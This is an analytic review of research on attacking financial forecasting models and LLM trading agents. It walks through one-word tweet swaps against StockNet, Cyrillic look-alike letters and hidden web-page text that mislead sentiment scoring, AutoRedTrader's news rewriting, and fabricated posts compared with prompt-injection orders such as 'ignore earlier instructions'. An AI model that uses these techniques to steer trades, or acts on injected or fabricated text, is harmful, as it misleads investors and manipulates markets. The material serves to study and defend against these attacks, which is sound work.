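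The F1 scores give nearly the same information as the ASR. Every attacked forecast was correct to begin with, so F1 starts at 1 and falls roughly in proportion to the ASR, reaching 0.84 for StockNet under JO replacement. The F1 of 0.85 for JO deletion on FinGRU looks wrong, because the ASR there is only 10.2%, while JO replacement has the same F1 with an ASR of 16.4%. The researchers may have copied the figure from the other table.

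FinLSTM was unusual in that random replacement alone flipped 11.9% of its correct forecasts, more than twice the rate for FinGRU, although the two models differ only in the type of memory unit. JO added less than five percentage points. Many of FinLSTM's forecasts may have been close to 50%, so that almost any extra tweet could flip them. Retraining the models from a different random start might also remove the difference, since the results come from only one trained network of each type.

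The experiment lacks an obvious control, which is adding an exact copy of a tweet. The copy would also alter the model's input, because the repeated message gets more weight in the day's average, and that alone would probably flip some forecasts. Xie and colleagues compare their attack only with adding no tweet and with adding a randomly altered copy. The random results are the nearest substitute for the missing control, and they suggest that choosing the tweet and word carefully accounts for about 12 of StockNet's 16.8 points but only about 5 of FinLSTM's 16.5.

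The ASRs may also understate how often a one-word change can work. On StockNet, JO flipped five percentage points more forecasts than AGO, so AGO must have missed many changes that would have worked. On FinLSTM, JO was the one that missed them. But an attacker who changes only one word hardly needs a solver. Five tweets of 20 words, with ten candidates for each word, have 1,000 possible one-word changes, and an attacker could quickly run all of them through a small network. This search would find a successful change whenever one existed. Xie and colleagues don't report trying it, so the true maximum success rate for a one-word change is unknown.

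The only attack the researchers tested that works without access to the model is the random one, which flipped 4.5% of StockNet's correct forecasts. Their experiments therefore don't support what one of them, Dakuo Wang, told IBM Research, that a manipulator needs only a few hundred fake accounts and no access to an investor's model or data.

### Deleting words and raising the budget

Deleting a word gives the attacker fewer options, because a 20-word tweet has only 20 one-word deletions. The ASR fell accordingly, by an average of 5.1 percentage points for JO and 4.1 for AGO.

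On FinLSTM, calculated deletions worked about as often as random ones. JO flipped 12.1% of correct forecasts, AGO 11.6% and the random attack 11.9%. Random deletion and random replacement also had the same success rate on this model. The extra copy of the tweet seems to have caused most of the flips and the missing word very few, though only a test with unaltered copies could confirm this. AGO's result is another sign that its search was poor, because a solver that always found the best deletion could never do worse than random deletion.

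Xie and colleagues also let JO copy more tweets and change more words in each in attacks on StockNet. The ASR rose only slightly, and further increases in tweets or words made less and less difference. They concluded that copying one tweet and changing one word was the most efficient budget.

The paper doesn't explain why extra changes helped so little. One reason may be that a stock had only about five tweets a day, so the solver soon ran out of good ones to copy. Each further copy also repeats genuine text, which may support the original forecast. If StockNet gave a rise a 90% chance, a few odd words were unlikely to bring it below 50%. The solver may also have missed better attacks, since larger budgets create far more combinations to search. Because a single post achieves most of what many posts would, the attack is hard to detect by its volume.

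### Would a reader notice?

Xie and colleagues say their copies are close enough in meaning to the originals to fool human readers. They published ten successful examples, all of which changed the forecast from a rise to a fall.

| Solver | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| AGO | to be filled in on Tuesday | to be exercised in on Tuesday |
| AGO | Mover and Shakers | Shoulder and Shakers |
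| AGO | Latest information on #stocks | Latest advance on #stocks |
| AGO | Top Buy Stocks | Top unsettled Stocks |
| AGO | might want to buy | might confirm to buy |
| JO | want to Sell | announce to Sell |
| JO | Stock Alert Service | Stock preserving Service |
| JO | Is it breakout time | Is it appealing time |
| JO | Latest information on #stocks | Latest discovery on #stocks |
| JO | at moment | at playday |

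Only "Latest advance" and "Latest discovery" could pass as ordinary English, and neither means quite the same as "Latest information". The other eight are ungrammatical or make no sense. Researchers usually publish their better examples, so the unpublished ones are unlikely to be more convincing.

The paper's only other support is a vocabulary comparison. Xie and colleagues used a program that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories to compare the words their solvers chose with financial writing and 15 other kinds of text. The solvers' words were closer to financial writing than randomly chosen words were. But the comparison covers whole collections of words, so it can't show whether a particular sentence reads naturally. For example, "unsettled" fits in a financial article but makes no sense in "Top unsettled Stocks".

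Other word-swapping attacks have the same problem, including some that choose their words more carefully. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether altered passages kept the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Passages altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28 and those altered by another attack averaged 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered passages. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's rules until people accepted the changes, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

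Two other studies had similar findings. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), paid participants compared original and replacement words from several attacks. They tended to say that the meaning had not been preserved, whether or not they saw the rest of the sentence. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang (2022) examined four common ways of generating replacements and found that a large fraction of the replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Some methods ignore that a word can have several senses, which also caused the problem with "filled".

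If better rules for choosing replacement words reduced the ASR on StockNet by the same proportion as for TextFooler, it would fall from 16.8% to about 4%, roughly what random changes achieve now. That is only a guess, because TextFooler was tested on classifiers of film and restaurant reviews and could change many words. Nobody seems to have measured how well the tweet attack works with replacements that people accept.

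Bad English matters less on Twitter than it would in a newspaper. One of the original tweets already had "migh" for "might", and the attack could succeed without fooling a person, because a trading program may collect thousands of posts that no employee reads. A change of meaning is a more serious objection, because the flipped forecast may then be a sensible response rather than a fault. The change to "Top unsettled Stocks", for example, removed a recommendation, which could reasonably make a model less optimistic. The BHP example is better evidence of a fault, because the forecast flipped even though "exercised" added no information about the company.

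The examples also show that these models had learned from promotional posts. Seven of the ten original tweets are stock tips or advertisements that list several ticker symbols, such as one for an alert service that claimed to have made $240,000 the day before. They contain almost no news about the companies. A filter for promotional posts would have removed them and their altered copies, possibly without making the forecasts worse. Without such a filter, a tweet that names five companies could enter the input for all five, so one copy might disturb several forecasts. Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

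### From flipped forecasts to lost accuracy

If a model is right 60% of the time and the attack flips 16.8% of its correct forecasts, the share it still gets right is

0.60 × (1 − 0.168) = 0.499

or 49.9%.

But an attacker can't know in advance which forecasts are correct, and flipping a wrong forecast makes it right. If wrong forecasts flip at the same rate, accuracy becomes

0.60 × (1 − 0.168) + 0.40 × 0.168 = 0.566

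or 56.6%. The model loses about a third of its advantage over chance instead of all of it. In general, if *a* is the original accuracy and *s* the flip rate for every forecast, the new accuracy is *a* − *s*(2*a* − 1). The attacker would have to flip half of all forecasts to bring the model down to 50%.

The loss could be even smaller, because a model is often less certain when it is wrong, and uncertain forecasts are easier to flip. If 25.2% of the wrong forecasts flipped along with 16.8% of the correct ones, accuracy would stay at 60%. Xie and colleagues attacked only correct forecasts, so their results don't show how much accuracy a real victim would lose.

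An original accuracy of 60% is also high, since the best system in *TRACE* reached 55.1%. Starting from 55.1%, a flip rate of 16.8% would lower accuracy to 45.8% if it applied only to correct forecasts, but only to 53.4% if it applied to all forecasts.

These calculations assume that the attacker posts about every stock on every trading day. For 88 stocks, that would require about 22,000 copied tweets a year. Someone who attacked one forecast in ten would reduce accuracy only from 60% to about 59.7%.

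Few attackers would care about a model's average accuracy, though. Someone who wants a fund to sell a particular share needs to turn one forecast of a rise into a forecast of a fall, whether or not the original forecast was right. The relevant figure for them is the flip rate, ideally split into rises and falls, but the paper gives only the combined rate. A one-in-six chance per attempt is poor if the attacker needs a particular trade on a particular day, but anyone who can run the victim model can test a change beforehand and post only if it works. Genuine tweets that arrive later could still spoil the attack.

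### Replications and later attacks

Xie and colleagues released their code, the prepared data and the trained victim models, so other researchers could repeat the experiment fairly easily. The release includes a fourth victim, labelled HAN, that isn't in the published results. Running the released models again would only check the original calculations. A more useful replication would train each model several times, add unaltered copies of tweets as a control, and attack incorrect forecasts as well as correct ones. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

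Despite the lack of follow-up, researchers remain interested in the data. *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* (2025) calls the StockNet dataset a standard benchmark and lists six studies that used it, but it tests the quality of forecasts, not attacks on them. In late 2025, Yan and colleagues still described research on adversarial weaknesses in finance as limited.

The closest later work attacks financial text classifiers instead of price forecasters. Liu and colleagues used about 25,000 tweets, forum posts and news sentences with labels such as "positive" or "bullish". When they tried TextFooler on FinBERT, it succeeded on 6% to 9% of all the texts in each group. Their own method, which adds a whole passage that a language model rewrites into fluent English, succeeded up to 93.4% of the time. Part of that gap may come from a weak baseline, because TextFooler had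 success rates above 80% in tests by Morris and colleagues. The two attacks also differ greatly in how much text they may alter or add.

Attackers of newer systems now mostly invent news instead of looking for single words to change. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), one false article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way. Wang and Saxena changed an average of 61.7% of a trading agent's decisions across 15 stocks. These rates can't be compared directly with StockNet's 16.8%, because the target systems, the amount of added text and the cases counted all differ.

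## Disguised and rewritten text against sentiment models

Unlike the neural networks that Xie and colleagues attacked, many trading systems first turn each text into a sentiment score and then combine that score with a price forecast. An attacker can mislead such a system by changing only the score, without knowing anything about the price model.

### From headline to order

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a system of this kind and then attacked it. The system trades ten large American shares and makes at most one decision per share per day. A language model matches each headline to a company and scores it from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). In the paper's example, a headline about Google shares rising after good earnings becomes "GOOGL, +0.84".

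The system averages each share's scores for the day, then averages the last seven days to smooth out jumps. Meanwhile, an LSTM reads 50 days of prices and trading volumes and forecasts the next day's price. The trading signal is

signal = *w*ₚ × Δ + *w*ₙ × *s*

where Δ is the forecast price change as a fraction, *s* is the seven-day sentiment average, and the two weights add up to 1. The system buys if the signal is above a threshold, sells short if it is below minus the threshold, and otherwise holds cash.

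The example below uses real scores from before and after an attack for nine headlines about the chipmaker Nvidia on 1 August 2024. The other numbers are invented: weights of 0.98 for price and 0.02 for sentiment, a threshold of 0.01, a forecast rise of 0.3%, and an average score of 0.50 on each of the six earlier days.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the day | 0.50 | −0.89 |
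| Seven-day average | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Price part of the signal | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Sentiment part of the signal | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Signal | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Decision | Buy | Hold cash |

The day's score falls by 1.39, but smoothing reduces the fall to 0.20. That is enough to cancel the purchase but not to cause a short sale, which would require the seven-day average to drop below about −0.65. Smoothing also keeps the false score in the average for seven days, so one day's attack can affect a week of decisions.

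A small sentiment score can change a trading decision when the price forecast is close to the current price. *Not All News Is Equal* (2026), a study of aluminium prices, compares forecasts made with and without news sentiment. In December 2021, aluminium cost $3,052.88 a ton. The model without sentiment forecast $3,044.21, which meant a short sale. The model with sentiment had a mildly positive score of 0.18 and forecast $3,088.49, which meant a purchase. The price rose to $3,347.41, so the purchase gained 9.64% and the short sale would have lost as much. A false score could reverse a trade in the same way, although the score may not explain the whole gap between these two forecasts, because they came from different models.

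In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) used gradients to construct changes to sentiment or market variables that would mislead a trading model, and followed the effects through to its trades. An attacker who can supply only text must also find words that produce the desired sentiment score. Public sentiment models make this easier, because anyone can download FinBERT and see how it scores a text, even if the trading firm keeps its price model and weights secret.

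### Look-alike letters and hidden text

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic capital A. Swapping one for the other leaves a word looking the same to a person but changes the input to a language model. Before the model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed list of common words and word parts. A well-known company name usually matches one or two entries, which the model has learned to associate with the company. If some letters are Cyrillic, those entries no longer match, and the tokeniser falls back on rare fragments. These fragments seldom appeared together in the model's training data, so it may not connect them with the company.

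Rizvani and colleagues put Cyrillic letters into company names. Before the attack, the system matched eight of the nine Nvidia headlines to Nvidia, and afterward it matched none. The sentiment scores hardly changed, because the other words stayed the same. Eight moved by 0.08 or less and the ninth by 0.22, and none changed sign. The attack therefore removes news from the system instead of reversing its meaning. Removing bad news can help the victim, and in some trials the system earned more after the attack.

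Their other attack added a short negative phrase in web-page code that browsers don't display. Readers saw only the original headline, but the model also received the hidden phrase. Seven of the nine Nvidia scores changed from positive to negative, and the two that were already negative fell further. The sentiment model correctly treated the phrase as negative, so the fault lay in giving it text that readers couldn't see.

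The researchers repeated both attacks across ten shares and 14 months, in about 8,000 trials. Each trial altered every headline about one share on one day. They began with FinBERT, then replaced it with other models. The paper reports results for ten models, although its abstract gives the number as nine. All were tested in 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Headlines matched to the right company | The same with look-alike letters | Scores that changed sign with hidden text |
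|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| O3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% | 35.7% | 80.7% |
| 4o-mini | 89.4% | 14.1% | 46.0% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

Rizvani and colleagues say that look-alike letters misled the FinBERT system on 99.1% of headlines, but that figure includes the roughly 10% that the system couldn't match to a company even before the attack. The result is also puzzling because FinBERT only classifies sentiment and can't name a company, so another program presumably did the matching.

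O3 did best. The researchers attributed this to its reasoning ability, which let it recognise and correct the Cyrillic letters. But reasoning ability alone can't explain the result, because O3 Pro, a version of the same model that spends longer on each answer, got fewer than half of the altered headlines right.

Some of the hidden-text figures are hard to reconcile. A change from +1 to −1 lowers a score by 2, so if 45% of headlines changed in that direction, the average should fall by about 0.9, but the reported fall for GPT-4o is 0.04. Either nearly as many scores rose as fell, which a negative phrase shouldn't cause, or the researchers calculated the two figures differently.

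The evidence on trading decisions has a similar problem. The paper reports the percentage of days on which look-alike letters affected the trading system. For every model except FinBERT, this percentage equals the drop in matching accuracy to one decimal place, such as 8.3 for O3 and 44.5 for GPT-5. Separate measurements of headlines and trading days would be very unlikely to agree this closely nine times. The results are therefore better evidence about reading errors than about the resulting trades and returns, including the worst reported loss of 17.7 percentage points.

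### How trading firms collect text

Both attacks require someone who can change a headline before the trading system receives it, such as a dishonest editor or a hacker who intercepts the news feed. A company could also disguise bad news in its own announcements.

To find out whether this was realistic, Rizvani and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 83 people working in financial technology in September 2025. They received 27 replies, including 12 from asset managers and eight from hedge funds. Respondents could give more than one answer about who prepares their news data:

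| Who prepares the news | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv | 16 (59%) |
| An in-house team | 10 (37%) |
| Shared responsibility | 8 (30%) |
| A trading platform or broker | 3 (11%) |

Nineteen respondents said people in their industry at least somewhat commonly used AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading, but only nine said they used AI, or planned to use it, to score news sentiment. All but three thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. The sample is too small to represent the industry, and these questions were about news, not social-media posts.

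The researchers also checked the default settings of common web-scraping software. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, while newspaper3k removed some of it. None of the four converted look-alike letters into ordinary ones. Two trading platforms, QuantConnect and OpenBB, lacked protection against either attack. The disguises can therefore survive standard software, but a firm or its data provider may add its own filters.

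### Rewriting in ordinary words

An attacker can also reword a text using only ordinary, visible characters. Markus Leippold's *Sentiment Spin* (2023), an early study of this method, used the language model GPT-3 to reword financial sentences. Sentiment scores based on word lists were easy to manipulate because the new wording could avoid the listed negative words. Models that take context into account were more resistant.

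A newer attack, described in Johnsen's *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, had more success against such models. It used a general-purpose language model to rewrite the text and check the quality of the new versions, and it needed no access to the target model's gradients. The rewording changed FinBERT's answer on 30% of the sentences attacked in Financial PhraseBank, a standard collection from financial news, and FinGPT's on 22%. In a collection of financial tweets, it changed FinBERT's answer 54% of the time.

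The tweets were probably easier to attack more because the models hadn't trained on them than because they were tweets. Johnsen describes both the tweets and SEntFiN, a collection of news headlines, as out-of-sample, and the attacks also changed FinBERT's classification of 50% of the sentences in SEntFiN. The models relied on words such as "up" and could misjudge figures that appeared without them.

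Johnsen thinks readers would see little difference between the original and reworded sentences, but the same model wrote and checked the new versions, so independent readers would need to confirm this.

Klement, in *Tripping up sentiment indicators*, doubts that outsiders could easily exploit this kind of weakness. He argues that hedge funds typically use real Twitter data or official news feeds, so an attacker would have to hack into the feed. This objection is good for official news but weak for Twitter, where an attacker's tweets are also real Twitter data. Klement worries more about ordinary journalism, because a reporter's innocent choice of words can also change a score.

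### AutoRedTrader

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automated the rewriting of news to mislead a trading agent. The agent retrieves news, combines it with market data and its memory of earlier days, and decides whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin. It has no separate sentiment stage.

AutoRedTrader changes what the agent reads in three ways:

- **Bias framing** adds text to the agent's own instructions to encourage overconfidence, fear of losses, reliance on an initial figure, following the crowd, or a preference for evidence that confirms an earlier view.
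- **Small changes** alter a real news item, for example its tone, the cause of an event, a figure, the period a figure refers to, or the company involved.
- **Rewriting** puts the altered item into an academic or journalistic style if an automatic detector flags it as false.

A filter then keeps only items that are similar to the original and hard to detect. Small changes in wording can still change the meaning substantially, since one type turns good news into bad and another can alter dollar amounts by half or more.

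The system also learns from the victim's decisions. It chooses each type of change with probability

*P*(type) = (1 + *αh*) ÷ the sum of (1 + *αh*) over all types

where *h* is how often that type has already changed a decision and *α* sets how strongly past success counts. Suppose *α* is 1 and there are eight types. If one has worked three times and the others never, it has a 4 in 11 chance of selection, and each of the others has 1 in 11.

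The researchers tested the attack on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023, adding false items to the genuine news every day. The attack success rate here is the share of all 60 decisions that differed from those the agent made with clean news. The table also covers three general methods of producing misleading text, which the researchers adapted for financial news.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Decisions changed | Agent's return |
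|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.50% |
| LIFE | 73.00% | 15.00% (9 of 60) | 39.86% |
| Pliny | 35.00% | 16.67% (10 of 60) | 52.73% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 43.67% | 21.67% (13 of 60) | 44.18% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69.00% | 26.67% (16 of 60) | 22.27% |
| AutoRedTrader without bias framing | 63.33% | 23.33% (14 of 60) | 39.36% |
| AutoRedTrader without feedback | 64.00% | 21.67% (13 of 60) | 40.13% |
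| AutoRedTrader without rewriting | 66.00% | 18.33% (11 of 60) | 21.64% |

AutoRedTrader changed only three more decisions than AutoRedTeamer. With 60 decisions, the standard error on its success rate is nearly six percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also lacks a second run with clean news, which would show how often the agent changes its decisions without an attack. An early change can also affect later decisions through the agent's memory.

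The full attack requires editing the agent's instructions, which an ordinary user can't do, so the 23.33% figure without bias framing is more relevant. Even that version used feedback about the agent's decisions and returns, and the researchers didn't test an attack with neither advantage. In both versions, over 60% of what the agent retrieved was false, a share that would be hard to reach for a heavily discussed asset.

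Changing the agent's decisions also didn't reliably reduce its return, which barely fell under the full attack and rose under all three rival attacks.

### What carries over to social media

Rizvani and colleagues used headlines from the data provider Refinitiv, and AutoRedTrader used financial news articles. Of the rewriting results above, only the 54% for FinBERT came from tweets. Liu, Yu and colleagues list coordinated social-media campaigns among the forms of misinformation they didn't fully explore.

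The hidden-text attack doesn't work in an ordinary post on X, because users can't add web-page code to their posts. But a trading agent that searches the web may also read pages that an attacker controls. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues studied web pages with altered fonts in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*. These fonts show people one text while a language model receives another. The attacks used hidden instructions, not false company news.

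Look-alike letters work in posts, but they would have limited use in a company's name. A search for a ticker symbol would miss a post with a disguised symbol, and an attacker can't disguise the name in other people's posts. An attacker could disguise other words in their own post so that the model reads it differently from people. Tokenisation would cause the same kind of trouble with those words, but Rizvani and colleagues didn't test this.

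Rewording carries over most easily because it needs no special characters or access. But a reworded post is added to the genuine texts and doesn't replace them. If an attacker had added one post with a score of −0.94 to the nine Nvidia headlines, the day's average would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.36, and the seven-day average by 0.02. That is about a tenth of the effect of altering all nine headlines, and the system in the example would still have bought the shares.

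Posting more copies may not help if the system merges similar texts. Kargarzadeh and colleagues' pipeline, for example, merges news articles from a 30-day window when their similarity reaches 0.90.

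## Fabricated posts against trading agents built on language models

A fabricated post reports a plausible event that never happened, written as ordinary news. It contains no odd word choices, disguised letters or hidden text. A trading agent that treats the report as true may buy or sell because of it.

### False reports and false orders

A fabricated post can lead an agent to make a bad trade even when the agent reads the post correctly and reasons sensibly from it. For example, if a post falsely reports that a chief executive has been arrested, selling might be the right decision if the report were true. A meaningless word swap, by contrast, succeeds only because of a flaw in the model.

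A prompt injection is text that instructs a language model, for example, to ignore its owner's rules. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and can treat an attacker's instructions as its owner's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Software can search for such instructions, since a genuine news item wouldn't normally contain text like "ignore earlier instructions".

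A fabricated post contains no instructions, so a search for them finds nothing. Wang and Saxena point out that the agent's owner has told it to treat news as evidence and act on it. It can therefore obey all its owner's rules and still make the trade the attacker wants. An agent that ignored the news would be safe from false reports but lose much of its purpose.

Recent agents resist most instructions from strangers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the attack passed a test of concealment. *LivePI* (2026), which gave five models working email, web and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet, reports success rates from 10.7%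 to 29.6%. A model that refuses instructions from strangers may still treat their fabricated news as true.

### The test agent

Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent to compare the two kinds of attack. It consists of about 130 lines of code and a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. They chose this model because news loses its trading value quickly and a private investor would want to run the agent on many stocks at little cost.

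For each decision, the agent receives a stock's recent prices, technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices and volumes), the agent's current holdings and cash, and a passage of news. It is instructed to follow the trend, leaning towards buying if the price is above both its 20-day and 50-day moving averages and towards selling if the price is below both. The agent answers with "buy", "sell" or "hold", a number of shares, and the prices at which it would later close the trade.

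The researchers tested it on 15 American stocks, from Apple and Microsoft to smaller companies such as Lumentum. The agent owned no shares at the start. Without an attack, it decided to buy five of the stocks and to do nothing about the other ten. The researchers then added one false post to the news and asked for the decision again, ten times for each combination of post and stock. The attack success rate was

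ASR = runs in which the action or the number of shares changed ÷ all runs

They also repeated the question 150 times with no post added, and the decision never changed. Random variation in the model's answers therefore can't explain the results.

### Fabricated information against instructions

The main test used 25 fabricated posts, five for each of five techniques, and 20 texts containing instructions to the agent. There were 3,750 runs with the fabricated posts and 3,000 with the instructions. Including the smaller experiments, the study covers about 10,000 decisions.

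| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False facts | 79.1% |
| Fake technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claims about sentiment | 50.7% |
| **All fabricated information** | **61.7%** |
| Orders that claim special authority | 22.8% |
| Orders to ignore or change the agent's instructions | 16.9% |
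| Attempts to get round the agent's trading rules | 8.9% |
| Orders to misuse tools | 6.7% |
| **All orders** | **13.8%** |

Even vague claims about sentiment changed more than twice as many decisions as the most effective orders. The average for orders slightly understates their effect, because it includes orders to misuse tools and this agent had none. Wang and Saxena calculate that the average rises to 16.2% without those orders, which makes false information 3.8 times as effective as orders instead of 4.5 times.

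The number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. All the main tests used the same trading day, and the ten repetitions of a post usually gave similar answers. On three of the stocks the ASR was exactly 40%, as it would be if ten of the 25 posts worked every time and the rest never did. With the 15 stocks as the sample, the standard error on the 61.7% is about five percentage points. The gap between false information and orders is still far too large to be due to chance, and false information did better on every stock.

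It is harder to say how much of the 61.7% comes from what the posts claimed. Orders changed about 47% of decisions on Amazon, Netflix and the cloud company Nebius, but only about 6% on the other twelve stocks. Fabricated posts also worked best on these three. The agent may already have been close to a different decision on them, so almost any extra text could have changed its decision. A harmless post about the company would have tested this, but the control runs added no text, a gap the researchers acknowledge.

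The 14% for orders also isn't an upper limit, because the 20 texts were fixed in advance. Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a survey of published trading agents, lists rates of 63.3% for GPT-5.4 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro when attackers adapt their orders to get past a model's defences, though these come from general tests rather than trading. Information and orders can overlap. One published example of one-sided evidence tells the agent to consider only the evidence in the post, which is itself an order.

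AutoRedTrader, which Liu and colleagues tested on Bitcoin trading, had a much lower success rate than Wang and Saxena's attack, 26.67% by a very similar measure. One likely reason is that AutoRedTrader keeps its false items close to real stories, while Wang and Saxena could invent events as dramatic as they liked. Wang and Saxena's agent also had no memory of earlier days to compare with a new report.

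### What the agent was about to do

The results varied more by stock than by technique. Fabricated posts changed 87% of the agent's decisions about Amazon but only 34% of those about Microsoft. The agent's original plans partly explain this variation. The posts changed an average of 68% of decisions about the ten stocks it had planned to leave alone and 48% of those about the five it had planned to buy.

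Fake technical indicators changed 91% of decisions to do nothing but only 12% of decisions to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that false indicators can create a reason to trade but can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. The fake indicators pointed to a rising price, so a simpler possible explanation is that agents already going to buy had no reason to change their decision. These cases count as failed attacks, although the agents did what the post encouraged.

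False facts were the only technique that worked well in both situations. They changed 69% of the decisions that were originally to do nothing and all of those that were originally to buy. Two of the five false-fact posts changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. One was about a chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief who admitted to inflating revenue. With a sample of 15 stocks, the 95% confidence interval for those two posts' success rate is 78% to 100%.

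Not every changed decision would have led to a trade. The agent owned no shares, and its instructions describe selling only as a way to close an existing position. Changing "hold" to "sell" counts as a success, even though the agent might have had nothing to sell. Elsewhere, the paper treats such an order as a bet on a falling price, but the instructions don't mention such bets.

In another set of tests, each post imitated one of 22 kinds of event known to move share prices. The researchers sorted the events into seven groups and ran each post three times on each stock.

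| Type of event | Average ASR | Most effective | Least effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 66.7% | Export controls (87%) | Securities investigation (29%) |
| Management and insiders | 64.4% | Insider buys shares (78%) | Finance chief leaves (44%) |
| Corporate actions | 58.2% | Friendly takeover (78%) | Blocked takeover (40%) |
| Market structure | 54.4% | Unusual options buying (73%) | Options-driven price squeeze (36%) |
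| Economy | 48.9% | Inflation surprise (49%) | Only one event tested |
| Earnings and analysts | 45.6% | Profits above forecast (71%) | Profits below forecast (22%) |
| General sentiment | 25.6% | Positive (29%) | Negative (22%) |

Wang and Saxena conclude that the type of event predicts success better than the technique does. But the averages for each type are not very informative, because success rates vary widely within a type (from 29% to 87% for regulatory events alone) and several types contain only one or two events.

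Good news changed more decisions than bad news in every matched pair. For example, false reports of high profits changed 71% of decisions, while false reports of low profits changed 22%. The researchers attribute this to the agent's empty account, because an agent without shares can buy on good news but often has no trade to make on bad news. An agent that already owned the stock might show the opposite pattern.

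Most of the changes were also in the intended direction. Of the 543 changed decisions in this set, 474 (87%) became the action the post was meant to produce. In another 60, bad news turned a planned purchase into no trade, which is also a move in that direction. Posts about general sentiment produced the intended action only 52% of the time.

The agent's trading style also affected how often posts changed its decisions. On five stocks, posts changed 70% of decisions under aggressive instructions from the owner, 55% under moderate instructions and 28% under conservative ones. Posts never changed the conservative agent's decisions on the three stocks it planned not to trade, because its instructions allowed a trade only when the evidence was very clear. On the two stocks it planned to buy, posts changed 70% of its decisions.

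### Source names, urgent wording and other news

Wang and Saxena varied the wording of five false claims to find out which words mattered. The report of an executive's arrest changed the agent's decision every time in its original form, but never after they removed the reference to federal investigators, the reference to a trading halt or the urgent wording. Describing a claim as unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60% to 80%, and length made little difference. The researchers conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility and doesn't check whether a claim is true.

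The fall from 100% to 0% rests on thin evidence. The researchers tested each claim on only one stock, with five nearly identical runs per version. If the original wording was only just strong enough to change that one decision, a small edit could take the rate from 100% to 0%. Removing the mention of a trading halt also weakens the claim itself, because a halt is both a sign of credibility and a separate event that would worry any investor.

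The researchers also tested whether other news would dilute the post's effect. They added between 12 and 240 headlines about the market and the economy, and the post still changed the decision in all 60 runs, which covered three stocks. With 240 headlines added, the post made up about 0.4% of the items. It would have almost no effect at that share on a model that averages its texts, as StockNet does. A language model doesn't have to average them, so one dramatic item about the company can outweigh many general headlines.

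However, none of the added headlines contradicted the false claim. They came from a pool of only twelve general items, repeated as needed. After a false report of an arrest, a real agent might soon receive a denial from the company or reports from other news outlets that the executive is at work. Wang and Saxena leave tests with contradicting news to future work.

### Posts that had no effect

After seeing a post about the wrong company, the agent changed 7% of its decisions overall: 32% of those about Nvidia, 10% of those about Google, and none of those about Meta, Microsoft, Netflix or Dell. Some of these changes may have been reasonable. Bad news about Amazon, for example, could matter to Nvidia because Amazon buys large numbers of chips.

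Posts also failed when the agent already owned the stock. In a test on five stocks, eight posts changed 58% of decisions when the agent had no shares and 0% when it had some, whether the holding had gained or lost money. The researchers don't count this as robustness, because the agent chose to sell its shares even without a false post, so bad news couldn't change its decision. The result is weak evidence about an agent that plans to keep its shares, which is the usual situation for an investor.

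In their survey of trading agents, Wang and Saxena tested three newer low-cost models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon. The researchers varied the recent price change from −6% to +6% and added a false headline about a securities investigation in half of the cases. Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

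The models seldom sold without the headline. Luna never traded in those cases, while DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes sold after a large price drop. Other kinds of bad news had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced the investigation with a lower profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

A false report of a securities investigation was one of the least effective posts in the earlier study, at 29%, but the agent in that study had no shares to sell. The models and instructions also differed, so ownership may not explain the whole increase. Even so, the zero for agents that owned the stock clearly came from that agent's design and can't be generalized.

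### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena also tried five of their strongest posts on two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Two of the posts stated false facts, and the other three each used a different technique. The researchers used five stocks and ran each post three times.

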